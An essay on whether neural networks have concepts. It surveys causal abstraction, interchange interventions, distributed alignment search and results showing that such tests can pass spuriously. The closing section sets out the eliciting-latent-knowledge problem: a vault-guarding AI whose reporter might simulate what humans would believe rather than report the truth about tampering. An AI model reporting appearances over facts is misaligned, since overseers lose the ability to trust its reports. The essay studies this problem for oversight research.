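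Some people would take these plans as proof that the assistant lacks the concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that neural networks have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that serve many of the functions of a concept but sometimes fail in ways that show they are substitutes. An externalist would say that the assistant has the concept INJURED but a bad conception of injuries. On either view, the inspector should find the circumstances where the assistant's plans go wrong.

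Boge also describes cases where the strangeness is not a defect. A network may succeed because it has picked up a real pattern that no human has a concept for. If an assistant moves a patient to another ward for no apparent reason, it might have a false belief about injuries, or it might have noticed a risk that the staff missed. The label INJURED would be equally accurate in both cases, so the inspector would have to find out what the assistant believes about this patient and whether that belief is true.

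## How do interventions inside a network test for a concept?

The assistant that wanted to sedate everybody had picked up the word "injured" from the right people and deferred to doctors about its use. The inspector could not tell from either fact how the state behind the word would affect the assistant's plans. Under the causal-role criterion, a state carries a concept if the right things cause it and it has the right effects on what the system does next. A state would carry INJURED if wounds, fractures and reports of falls tended to cause it, and if it then led the system to call for treatment and avoid plans that hurt people.

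Functionalism, a family of views in the philosophy of mind, applies the same idea to mental states. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and makes its owner wince and pull away. That state might be a pattern of firing in one creature's brain and something quite different in another's. On this view, a nurse and a neural network can share a concept even though they have no parts in common. Inferential-role theories belong to the same family, since drawing an inference is one of the effects a state can have. The inspector could learn about inferences by asking questions, but to find out what one particular state causes, she has to change that state and watch what happens.

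### Information, use and error

The unrecorded fall illustrated three conditions on representation from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which let researchers check the criterion. In her wording, a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. A successful probe shows that the first condition holds. To test the second, Harding proposes altering the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether the system gets worse at its task.

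The hard part of an intervention is changing one concept without changing anything else. In "The man with the children waves at us", a network that chooses between "wave" and "waves" may need to represent both which nouns are singular and which noun goes with the verb. The same activations may carry both kinds of information, so an edit that obscures the number of the nouns could also obscure which one goes with the verb.

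Harding includes the third condition, about error, because people want to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a network that judges grammar rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if a state of the network can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps similar versions of the first two conditions but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. The inspector has her own reason to keep the third condition, which is that it distinguishes between her two readings of the direction.

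### Copying one variable between two runs

Psychologists test whether an animal can recognise a relation between relations by showing it two pairs of objects and asking whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two squares and two moons, because both pairs match, and for a square with a circle and a moon with a sun, because neither pair matches. The answer is "no" for two squares and a moon with a sun, because only one pair matches. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, pigeons have not, and children succeed from about the age of two with some help from symbols.

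An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, and answers "yes" if their values are the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network by hand to show what it would take for a network to follow this algorithm. Each object is a number. For each pair (x, y), the network has two units, which compute max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). Both units are 0 if the objects match, and one of them is positive if they don't. Later layers combine the four units into an answer.

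A researcher can test the network with an interchange intervention, like the swap of side counts in the triangle network. The source is the input that supplies the new values, and the base is the input that receives them. Here she copies the values of the two units for the second pair from the source to the base.

| Run | Objects | First-pair units | Second-pair units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
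| Base | 1, 1, 2, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | no |
| Source | 3, 4, 6, 6 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| Base with the source's second-pair units | 1, 1, 2, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts the same result. In the base input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Setting the second-pair variable to "match", its value in the source input, gives two matching pairs, so the answer becomes "yes".

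Both runs gave "no" before the copy, which makes the "yes" informative. If the researcher had copied the network's finished answer, she would have replaced one "no" with another. Several other guesses about what the copied part carries also predict "no":

| What the copied part carries | Answer after the copy |
|---|---|
| Whether the second pair matches | yes |
| Both objects of the second pair | yes |
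| Only the third object (the base would then compare 6 with 5) | no |
| The finished answer | no |
| Nothing that the network uses | no |

A single copy can't distinguish the top two rows, because a network that received both objects could still compare them afterwards. The last row shows how this test goes beyond probing. A probe could read a sentence's tense from Ravichander and colleagues' networks, even though the networks had no use for it. Copying the tense from one run to another would presumably have left their answers unchanged.

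### When a network follows an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is the relation between a network and an algorithm when such interventions always agree. It needs an alignment map, which says which part of the network goes with which variable and how to translate the numbers in that part into values of the variable. In the hand-built network, the second-pair variable goes with two units, and the translation is that equal units mean "match". Call the network N, the algorithm A, and the translation τ. Let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm. Then A is a causal abstraction of N if, for every intervention i under consideration,

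τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i)),

where Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same thing as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. For the copy in the example, both sides come to "first pair matches, second pair matches, yes".

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest, in the spirit of functionalism, that the part of the network inherits the variable's content. On this view, the two units represent "the second pair matches" because they have the same causal relations as this variable has in the algorithm. They assume that the inputs and outputs already mean something, so theories based on outside causes are still relevant to explaining that meaning.

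The two units meet Harding's conditions. Their values correlate with whether the second pair matches, and the network needs them to get the right answer. They can also be wrong. If a researcher sets them to 0, 3 while the network processes 1, 1, 6, 6, the network answers "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

Natural errors are harder to interpret. If a trained network follows the algorithm except that it treats 5 and 6 as a match, one can say that it follows the algorithm and misrepresents this pair. But the network also follows, without error, a second algorithm that differs from the first only in counting 5 and 6 as the same. Strictly, the second algorithm fits better. This is the plus and quus puzzle again. Geiger, Harding and Icard give two reasons one might still choose the first. A simpler algorithm may better predict future behaviour, and a larger system around the network may treat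 its answer about 5 and 6 as an error and push to correct it.

### Finding the variable in a trained network

Training rarely gives a variable its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons are mixtures:

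h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

Suppose a network computes "p and q" with two hidden neurons, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Copying p from the source into the base should change the answer from "false" to "true". The neuron h₁ looks like the neuron for p, but copying it gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we turn the axes by 20 degrees, one axis is exactly p and the other exactly q. Copying the value along the p axis gives 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

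*Distributed alignment search* looks for such a turn automatically:

1. Choose a layer of the network and, in a language model, a position in the text.
2. Start with some rotation of that layer's space, which gives a new set of perpendicular axes, and reserve the first k of them for the variable.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, replace the base's values on the k reserved axes with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
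4. Compare the output with the one that the algorithm predicts, and adjust the rotation to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over many pairs of inputs.
5. Freeze the rotation and test it on pairs that played no part in the training.

With only one reserved axis, this is an operation on a direction like the inspector's. If φ has length 1, the new activations are

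h(base) + (φ · h(source) − φ · h(base)) φ,

so the base keeps everything except its score along φ, which it takes from the source.

The result is an *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If 830 of 1,000 swaps match the prediction, the accuracy is 0.83. This has to be compared with the score from guessing, which is 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no task. The accuracy is also a weaker test than the equation, because it compares only the final outputs, while the equation also covers the intermediate variables (*Programmable Semantic Interventions*, 2026).

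### The first results

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on the two-pairs task, which it learned perfectly, and searched it for the two variables. In the first layer, swaps along the learned axes reached an accuracy of 1.00. Swaps of the best sets of whole neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60, and swaps of the neurons closest to the learned axes reached 0.73. These figures come from the pairs that trained the rotation. In the last layer the accuracy was about 0.5, presumably because the network had already combined the two relations into an answer.

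They then tested the rival explanation in the second row of the table above, that the network stores the objects and not the relation. They tried to split the part that carried "the first pair matches" into smaller parts, one of which would carry the identity of the first object. The best score was 0.51, no better than guessing, so this network does seem to compute the relation itself.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model. Its task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car" because every taxi is a car. The search found a part of BERT that behaved like the variable "the first word implies the second", again with an accuracy of 1.00. But this part could be split into two pieces, one for each word, with an accuracy of up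 to 0.98. It stored TAXI and CAR separately, and BERT apparently compared them later, so a researcher who relied on the perfect score alone would have mislabeled the part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price and asked it to say yes only if the price was between two others, such as $1.30 and $8.55. They wrote four algorithms that each answer every such question correctly.

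| Algorithm | Variable to find in Alpaca | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit first | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.5 |
| Check both limits separately | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.5 |
| Measure the distance from the middle of the range | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.6 |
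| Keep the range whole until the end | The range | 0.72 | about 0.6 |

Alpaca itself answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the top two scores are about as high as one could expect. The four algorithms give the same answers by different methods, just as halving a number and reading its last digit are two ways to check whether it is even. Alpaca's correct answers therefore could not have distinguished them, so interventions give the inspector evidence that comparing verdicts would not.

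An alignment also has to work on inputs other than those it was trained on. Wu and colleagues trained one on prices from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and it scored 0.95 on prices from 2.51 to 5.51. Alignments also scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text was added before the question and when the answer words changed from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". In an untrained network, the search had sometimes found alignments that scored as high as 0.69, but accuracy fell to zero on all of these checks.

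### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Later results are more mixed. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) again distinguished between equivalent algorithms, this time in GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained to evaluate "(a and b) or c". That formula has the same truth value as "(a or c) and (b or c)" for every combination of a, b and c, and the training examples gave only inputs and answers. The swaps showed that the model had learned to use the first formula.

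One part of the model behaved like the finished answer in about 78% of swaps. Li and colleagues sorted the inputs into groups within which the swaps worked, rather than reporting the score as a partial success, as many researchers would. They found that in one group "a and b" was always false. The answer in those cases is c, so a part that tracks only c behaves like the finished answer.

Another experiment used the same method on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the name by its position in the list. The model got over 98% of the questions right, but only 24% of the pairs of questions passed the swap test in both directions. The hypothesis held for questions about the first three statements and the last one but mostly failed for the six in between, a difference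 that an average over all ten would have hidden.

The third case was Llama-3.1-8B and the language people speak in a given city. The variable scored 14.3% on new pairs. Swaps worked about 98% of the time within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, but a part of the network that did nothing would also pass this test, because moving "English" from one English-speaking city to another should not change the answer.

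A test on arithmetic failed more clearly. When people add 47 and 38 on paper, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for this carry in two versions of a model. On new problems, the swaps gave the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. These scores don't prove that the models have no carry. Wu and colleagues caution that a search can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and that it covers only the algorithms researchers thought to try.

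The algorithm that fits a network is sometimes not the one a textbook would suggest. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about things that repeat in cycles, such as months. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports, using alignment search, that a difference in the numbers and a difference in the units each steer a model's comparisons, whereas a person might first convert both quantities to the same unit.

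### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An inspector wants to know what the assistant will do on future inputs, so a variable that works only on the inputs used to find it is of little use. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a child who has solved the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If she follows the algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also solve the task with arrows. If she fails, whatever state she has represents, at best, sameness within some narrower range of things.

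Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such variables help predict when a language model will answer correctly. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, including the one about prices. For each new question, they copied the variable's state from the model's run on that question into its runs on several questions it had already answered correctly. If those runs then produced the outputs that the algorithm predicts, they took this as a sign that the model was handling the new question in the usual way and would answer it correctly.

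The scores below are for the price task. Each is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Familiar questions | Questions in another currency format, such as lira |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| A probe trained on correct and wrong answers | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Copying the causal variable | 0.907 | 0.856 |

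The probe did best on familiar questions, but when the currency changed it was no better than the model's confidence. Performance fell much less with copying the variable, which was the best method in eight of ten such changes across the five tasks. This is good evidence that a state the network uses is a better guide to unfamiliar cases than a state that only correlates with success.

The copying method has limits. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where Huang and colleagues knew only a fragment of the algorithm, copying did slightly worse than the model's confidence on familiar questions (0.785 against 0.810). Some states in early layers had nearly perfect interchange-intervention accuracy but still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it gets the answer right. The method also predicts whether an answer will be correct, whereas the inspector would like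 to predict which plan an assistant will choose, and for many plans nobody has an answer key.

### Where the algorithm comes from

Huang and colleagues note that researchers typically propose the algorithm from what they already know about the task. The algorithm for the two-pairs task is a psychological hypothesis about how people solve it, and nobody has tested it by copying "the second pair matches" from one child's brain to another's. An accuracy of 1.00 is therefore evidence that the network fits the hypothesis. Whether people fit it has to be established separately, mostly from evidence about who succeeds and who fails at the task.

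The second link can be weak even for simple concepts. Some of the adults in Lupyan's experiments called 798 odd although they could state the rule for even numbers. An algorithm that checks the last digit describes what they know, but it never makes their mistake. A network that matched the algorithm perfectly would be less like them, in this respect, than one that sometimes called 798 odd. The inspector may not mind this, since she would rather have an assistant that is right about injuries than one that makes a tired nurse's mistakes. But then she is comparing the machine with a standard people have agreed on rather than with anything she has measured in a person.

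For INJURED, she doesn't even have a textbook algorithm. She could write a crude one, in which the notes determine a variable called "injured" and that variable determines which plans to avoid. She could then search the assistant for a part that behaves like the variable, and might find one with high accuracy on new pairs of notes. But to predict the results of the swaps, she would have to decide which patients count as injured, and she would use the hospital's files to do that. If every injured patient in her sample also has an entry in the log, she could rename the variable "recorded as injured" and the algorithm would make the same prediction for every swap.

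## Can a network pass the causal test without having the concept?

Renaming the variable changes only the inspector's name for the part she has found. Another reason for her to distrust a high interchange-intervention accuracy is that the score depends on the alignment map as well as the network. With enough freedom in choosing the map, a researcher can find a variable in a network that doesn't use it.

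### A circuit that never stores the second pair

Geiger, Harding and Icard show how a network can pass the causal test without having the concept. The obvious algorithm for the two-pairs task checks each pair for a match and compares the two results. They describe a second circuit for the task, in which one unit stores whether the first pair matches and another computes the answer directly from all four objects. The output copies the answer unit and ignores the first-pair unit, and no unit stores whether the second pair matches.

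Swapping the units one at a time shows the difference. Let the base be 1, 1, 2, 5 and the source 3, 4, 6, 6, so both answers are "no". If the researcher copies the value of "the first pair matches" from the source into the algorithm's run on the base, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and answers "yes". Copying the corresponding unit of the circuit leaves the output at "no". So does copying the answer unit, because the source's answer is also "no".

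Between them, though, the two units settle whether the second pair matches:

| Does the first pair match? (first unit) | Answer (answer unit) | Does the second pair match? (worked out) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |

The first and last columns also determine the answer, so the translation is one-to-one, meaning the researcher can translate in either direction without losing information. Suppose she now does her swaps on the first and last columns, with "yes, no" as the base and "no, yes" as the source. Copying the last column from the source gives "yes, yes", which translates back into "yes" for both the first unit and the answer unit. The circuit answers "yes", which matches the algorithm, and every other swap also gives the predicted answer.

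The same circuit passes because a swap can now rewrite the answer unit with a value that the translation has already computed. The rotations that distributed alignment search uses could not have done this, because no cut-off on a weighted sum of the two units separates the rows where the second pair matches from the rows where it doesn't.

### Walls that run programs

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone ran swaps on neural networks. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system runs a program if its states correspond to the program's states and follow one another in the right order. In 1988 he argued that this condition is too easy to meet. For example, if a wall passes through four different physical states in four seconds, we can label the first and third A and the second and fourth B. The wall then meets the condition for running a program that goes through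 the states A, B, A, B. John Searle wrote in 1992 that by this standard the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because they aim to show that such a condition makes it trivially true that a system runs a program.

The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened with other inputs, and the wall would not have matched it on those. David Chalmers added that each component of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the system. Interchange interventions seem to enforce both requirements, since they change one part at a time and check the effect. It was therefore reasonable to think that Putnam's argument did not apply to a causal test.

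### Any algorithm for a task fits any network that does it

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is not safe if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. Somebody could number the possible inputs one by one, as with finite texts or digital pictures.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps complete information about the input.
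3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some state of that layer would make the network give that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own place, in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

For any network that meets these conditions and any algorithm that solves the same task, the theorem guarantees an alignment map under which every interchange intervention on the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

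The assumptions are mostly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a language model with random starting weights, if we ignore computer rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though real models seem able to produce every word in their vocabularies.

The proof relies on layers keeping all the information about the input, because such a layer also fixes the value of any variable that depends on the input. The alignment map, in effect an enormous lookup table, can therefore compute that value, put it on its own axis, and encode the rest of the information on the other axes. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into activations. It may use a state the network would never reach by itself, and the third assumption ensures that some state gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

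An absurd example shows how easily a network can meet these conditions. Suppose the hospital assistant answers "accept" or "avoid" to each plan. We can write an algorithm whose first variable is whether the patient's notes contain an even number of letters. Its second variable is "same" if the notes are even and the assistant would answer "accept", or if they are odd and it would answer "avoid". Otherwise the second variable is "different". The algorithm works out the assistant's answer from these two variables, so it matches the assistant on every input. The fifth assumption holds automatically if we define the task as whatever the assistant does. If the other four hold, there is an alignment map under which changing "even" to "odd" while keeping the second variable fixed reverses the assistant's answer, as the algorithm predicts. Without limits on the map, the assistant would therefore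 count as using the concept EVEN NUMBER OF LETTERS to judge treatment plans under the causal-role criterion.

The theorem shows that the existence of a map alone is no evidence for either concept. It doesn't prove that the assistant lacks INJURED, since a nurse's brain might meet similar assumptions and nobody would conclude from this that she counts letters.

### When the map does the work

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They repeated the search for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" in a small network trained on the two-pairs task. With rotations, they reproduced the earlier result that the variables are much harder to find in the last layer. When they replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which is a more flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent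 finding about where the variables are located therefore disappeared. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80%.

Their other task used Pythia, a family of language models with versions saved throughout training. After "Ann and Beth found a mango. Beth gave it to", a model should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. The flexible maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two trained models that fail the task, though less well than with the untrained versions. The largest model began to master the task only around training step 3,000, but a map with eight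 layers scored nearly perfectly from the start of training and at every later step.

An untrained model has no skill at completing such sentences, so the skill must have come from training the map. Researchers had the same worry about probes, and Sutter and colleagues mention that others have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal methods.

Rotations followed the model's real ability much more closely. But small recurrent networks are known to store some sequences non-linearly, and a researcher who allows only rotations would miss variables of that kind. If the researcher allows any transformation, they will find variables that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way out. It may be less pressing for language models, since Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language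 model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some features of these models need more than one dimension.

### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains even when the map is restricted to linear functions. The paper begins with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". One neuron is added to the model to record whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect any output.

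Suppose a model's gender score is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model writes "are" when its score for grammatical number is above 0. We test an absurd algorithm in which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. We choose a direction φ halfway between the gender axis and the number axis, and swap the score along φ from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. This adds 1 to both scores in the sentence about the man.

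| | Gender score | Number score | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The algorithm predicts "are" and the model writes "are", although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. The swap turned part of a difference along the gender axis into a change along the number axis. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a *discriminative direction*, which separates inputs by some property, with a *steering direction*, which changes the output when activations are pushed along it.

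They prove that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions under fairly loose conditions. The two groups of inputs must lie far apart along the discriminative direction, with little spread inside each group, compared with the push needed to change the output. A rotation can also join the directions, but it needs a wider gap between the groups because it cannot amplify the difference it picks up.

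Real models contain such pairs of directions. The researchers tried the same absurd rule on pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters and handles gender and number correctly. They used a map that rotates the space and then applies a linear function to two of the new axes, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. Swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs, and did so more consistently across layers than with a plain rotation. In another model, Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT2-medium the two maps did about equally well, at 12 and 13, so a plain rotation may find parasites there too.

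No researcher would propose this rule, and it fails on ordinary sentences, since pythia-1b does not normally write "the woman are". Carrying in addition is a more serious case, because a published benchmark had treated it as a plausible variable. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. There is a carry in 47 + 38 and none in 21 + 15, so copying the carry value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 85 to 75. Rotations had failed to find a variable that behaves this way, but the slightly more flexible map found one, which worked best in layer 20.

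The researchers then trained the same kind of map so that copying the carry would change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Every version reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. A real carry changes a sum by 10, and there is no reason to expect Llama to connect it with a change of 3. Because the method also succeeds with 3, its success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama carries in this way.

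### Recognising a parasite

To test whether Llama needed the two dimensions that the map had picked out, Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted them and let the model finish its sums. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they deleted two random dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points. The chosen dimensions therefore mattered slightly more than random ones, but nearly half of all two-digit sums involve a carry, so a model that could no longer track carries should have failed on many more sums. The researchers point out that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama didn't need these dimensions.

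They also mapped the two dimensions by moving test prompts to points all over the plane and recording how the output changed at each one. For the carry and the gender rule, the original prompts all lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated the two classes of prompts was at right angles to the direction in which the output changed. For comparison, they mapped a variable that pythia-1b does use, the number of the subject, which controls the number of the verb. There, the original prompts already lay where the model writes verbs that match their subjects in number.

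These checks work best when the two properties are unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues require the two directions to be "causally independent" but define this only informally, and they rely partly on our knowledge that gender doesn't determine a verb's number. The inspector has no comparable knowledge. Suppose a direction for likely complaints causes the assistant to avoid a plan, and a search combines this direction with one that separates injured patients from uninjured ones. If the families of most injured patients complain, the notes about injured patients will already lie in the region where the assistant avoids plans, so the geometry would look like that of a genuine variable.

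### Earlier illusions, and several algorithms for one network

A few years before the work on parasite features, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap creates an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. The swap combines two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary among ordinary inputs but changes the output if something activates it. The combination looks like the variable the researcher wanted, but it works through a path that was inactive until she intervened.

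Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this need not be a defect. Later layers ignore some changes in an earlier layer's activations, and a genuine representation may lie partly along those ignored directions, so a swap that uses them isn't automatically spurious. They also argued that the illusions might come from particular ways of evaluating the method. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.) The reply is weaker against parasite features, because they don't depend on ignored or dormant directions. Pythia-1b uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose a verb. The combination is spurious because the model doesn't use one to decide the other.

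A separate problem is that a good alignment may not be unique. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it. A researcher who finds that her algorithm fits therefore can't conclude that no other does. If she finds the right algorithm in the wrong place, she will also be wrong about which part of the network carries the concept. Neither problem implies the other. For example, a network's only good alignment with an algorithm could still be a parasite.

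### Implementation is cheap, explanation is not

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. They agree that if any map is allowed, a network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, but they think this minimal notion of implementation is still useful. Even with an ugly map, a researcher can predict which changes inside the network will have which effects, and can make those changes one at a time. Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt that an explanation of a fixed list of inputs and outputs could be required to do more.

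But people usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training, not just to explain a fixed list. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore judge a mapping by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs. This requires the system itself to sort new cases under the old variable, as the child in their example should do with arrows. A vehicle foreign to how the system works is unlikely to do this. Linear maps may succeed because later layers can easily use what an earlier layer stores linearly, but Geiger, Harding and Icard don't make linearity a rule. They expect the right restriction to differ between brains and machines. They also concede that a representation defined purely by its causal role is not enough for this kind of explanation.

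Testing predictions on new cases does expose some false passes. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. A map that had found a real variable for "the giver is the person named first" should have worked for any name.

Parasite features can pass the same kind of check. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to let a sentence's topic control whether Llama 3.1 8B called the sentence positive or negative. Entertainment was meant to count as positive and food as negative, regardless of the adjectives. The training sentences used words such as "movie" and "meal", and the test sentences used new ones, such as "concert" and "breakfast". On the new words, swapping topics still multiplied the odds of the predicted label by about 37. A parasite combines two directions that each work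 for new words, so it isn't surprising that the combination does too.

The inspector therefore needs to predict both the effects of new swaps and what the system does when nobody intervenes. The gender rule and the topic rule immediately fail at the second task. The carry rule does well, because it gives the right answer to every sum and Llama nearly always does too. A more telling check, following Huang and colleagues, would be whether the state of the supposed carry predicts which sums Llama gets wrong. Sutter, Yao and colleagues didn't try this. If Llama doesn't use those two dimensions, their state should predict its mistakes poorly.

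Mistakes would also reveal the second circuit for the two-pairs task. When both of its units are right, the translated version fits every input, including new ones, so testing it on correct answers can't rule it out. But suppose the first unit wrongly registers a matching pair of arrows as different while the answer unit is right. According to the table, the translated value for the second pair is then also wrong, and the two errors cancel. Anyone who believed that the circuit compared two stored relations would have to say that it made two mistakes that cancelled every time. A much simpler explanation is that the output never depended on the first unit.

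Prediction is therefore a good way to rule out absurd concepts. Counting letters won't help anyone predict the assistant's plans better, unless the search for a map has memorised the answers. Prediction works less well where the inspector needs it most, because INJURED and RECORDED AS INJURED lead to the same predictions wherever the records are complete. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simpler algorithm will often predict better, but preferring it doesn't obviously favour INJURED, because a log entry is simpler to detect than damage to a body.

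They hold that claims about what a system represents are tied to what we want to explain. They accept what follows from this for explanation, but it is awkward for concept identity. An administrator who wants to predict the assistant's effect on the hospital's paperwork might do well with an algorithm whose variable is RECORDED AS INJURED, while a nurse who wants to predict what happens to patients does equally well with one whose variable is INJURED. Predictive success would justify both mappings. Yet whether the assistant shares the nurse's concept should not depend on who is asking, and the only way to choose between the mappings is to find inputs on which their predictions differ.

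## How can we tell a concept of a fact from a concept of its appearance?

An input on which two readings make different predictions helps us choose between them only if somebody knows the right answer for it. Knowing the answer is hard when one reading is about a fact and the other is about how the fact looks to people, because the two differ only on inputs that fool people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault.

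### The vault

An AI system protects the diamond by operating locks, traps and other devices in ways too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts the rest of a camera's video from its opening and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. A video looks good if the diamond stays on its pedestal, but also if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera or leaves a glass copy behind.

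The predictor seems to have the information that the owners lack, because it could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft unless its calculations somehow reflected the picture or the copy. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge.

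The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident about what happened. These can include clumsy tampering, such as a picture that slips and reveals the empty pedestal. But in every such case, "the diamond is there" and "it looks to a careful person as if the diamond is there" are either both true or both false.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A person uses one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The reporter has to calculate the person's variable from the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues describe two functions that would do this equally well in training.

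The *direct translator* searches the points for the diamond and converts its position into one of the person's values. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing glass copy, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is in the vault.

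Let z be the predictor's internal state, and let v(z) be the part of it that contains the video and the actions. Write D for the direct translation and H for the way a person draws conclusions. The two reporters compute

direct translator: D(z)  
human simulator: H(v(z)).

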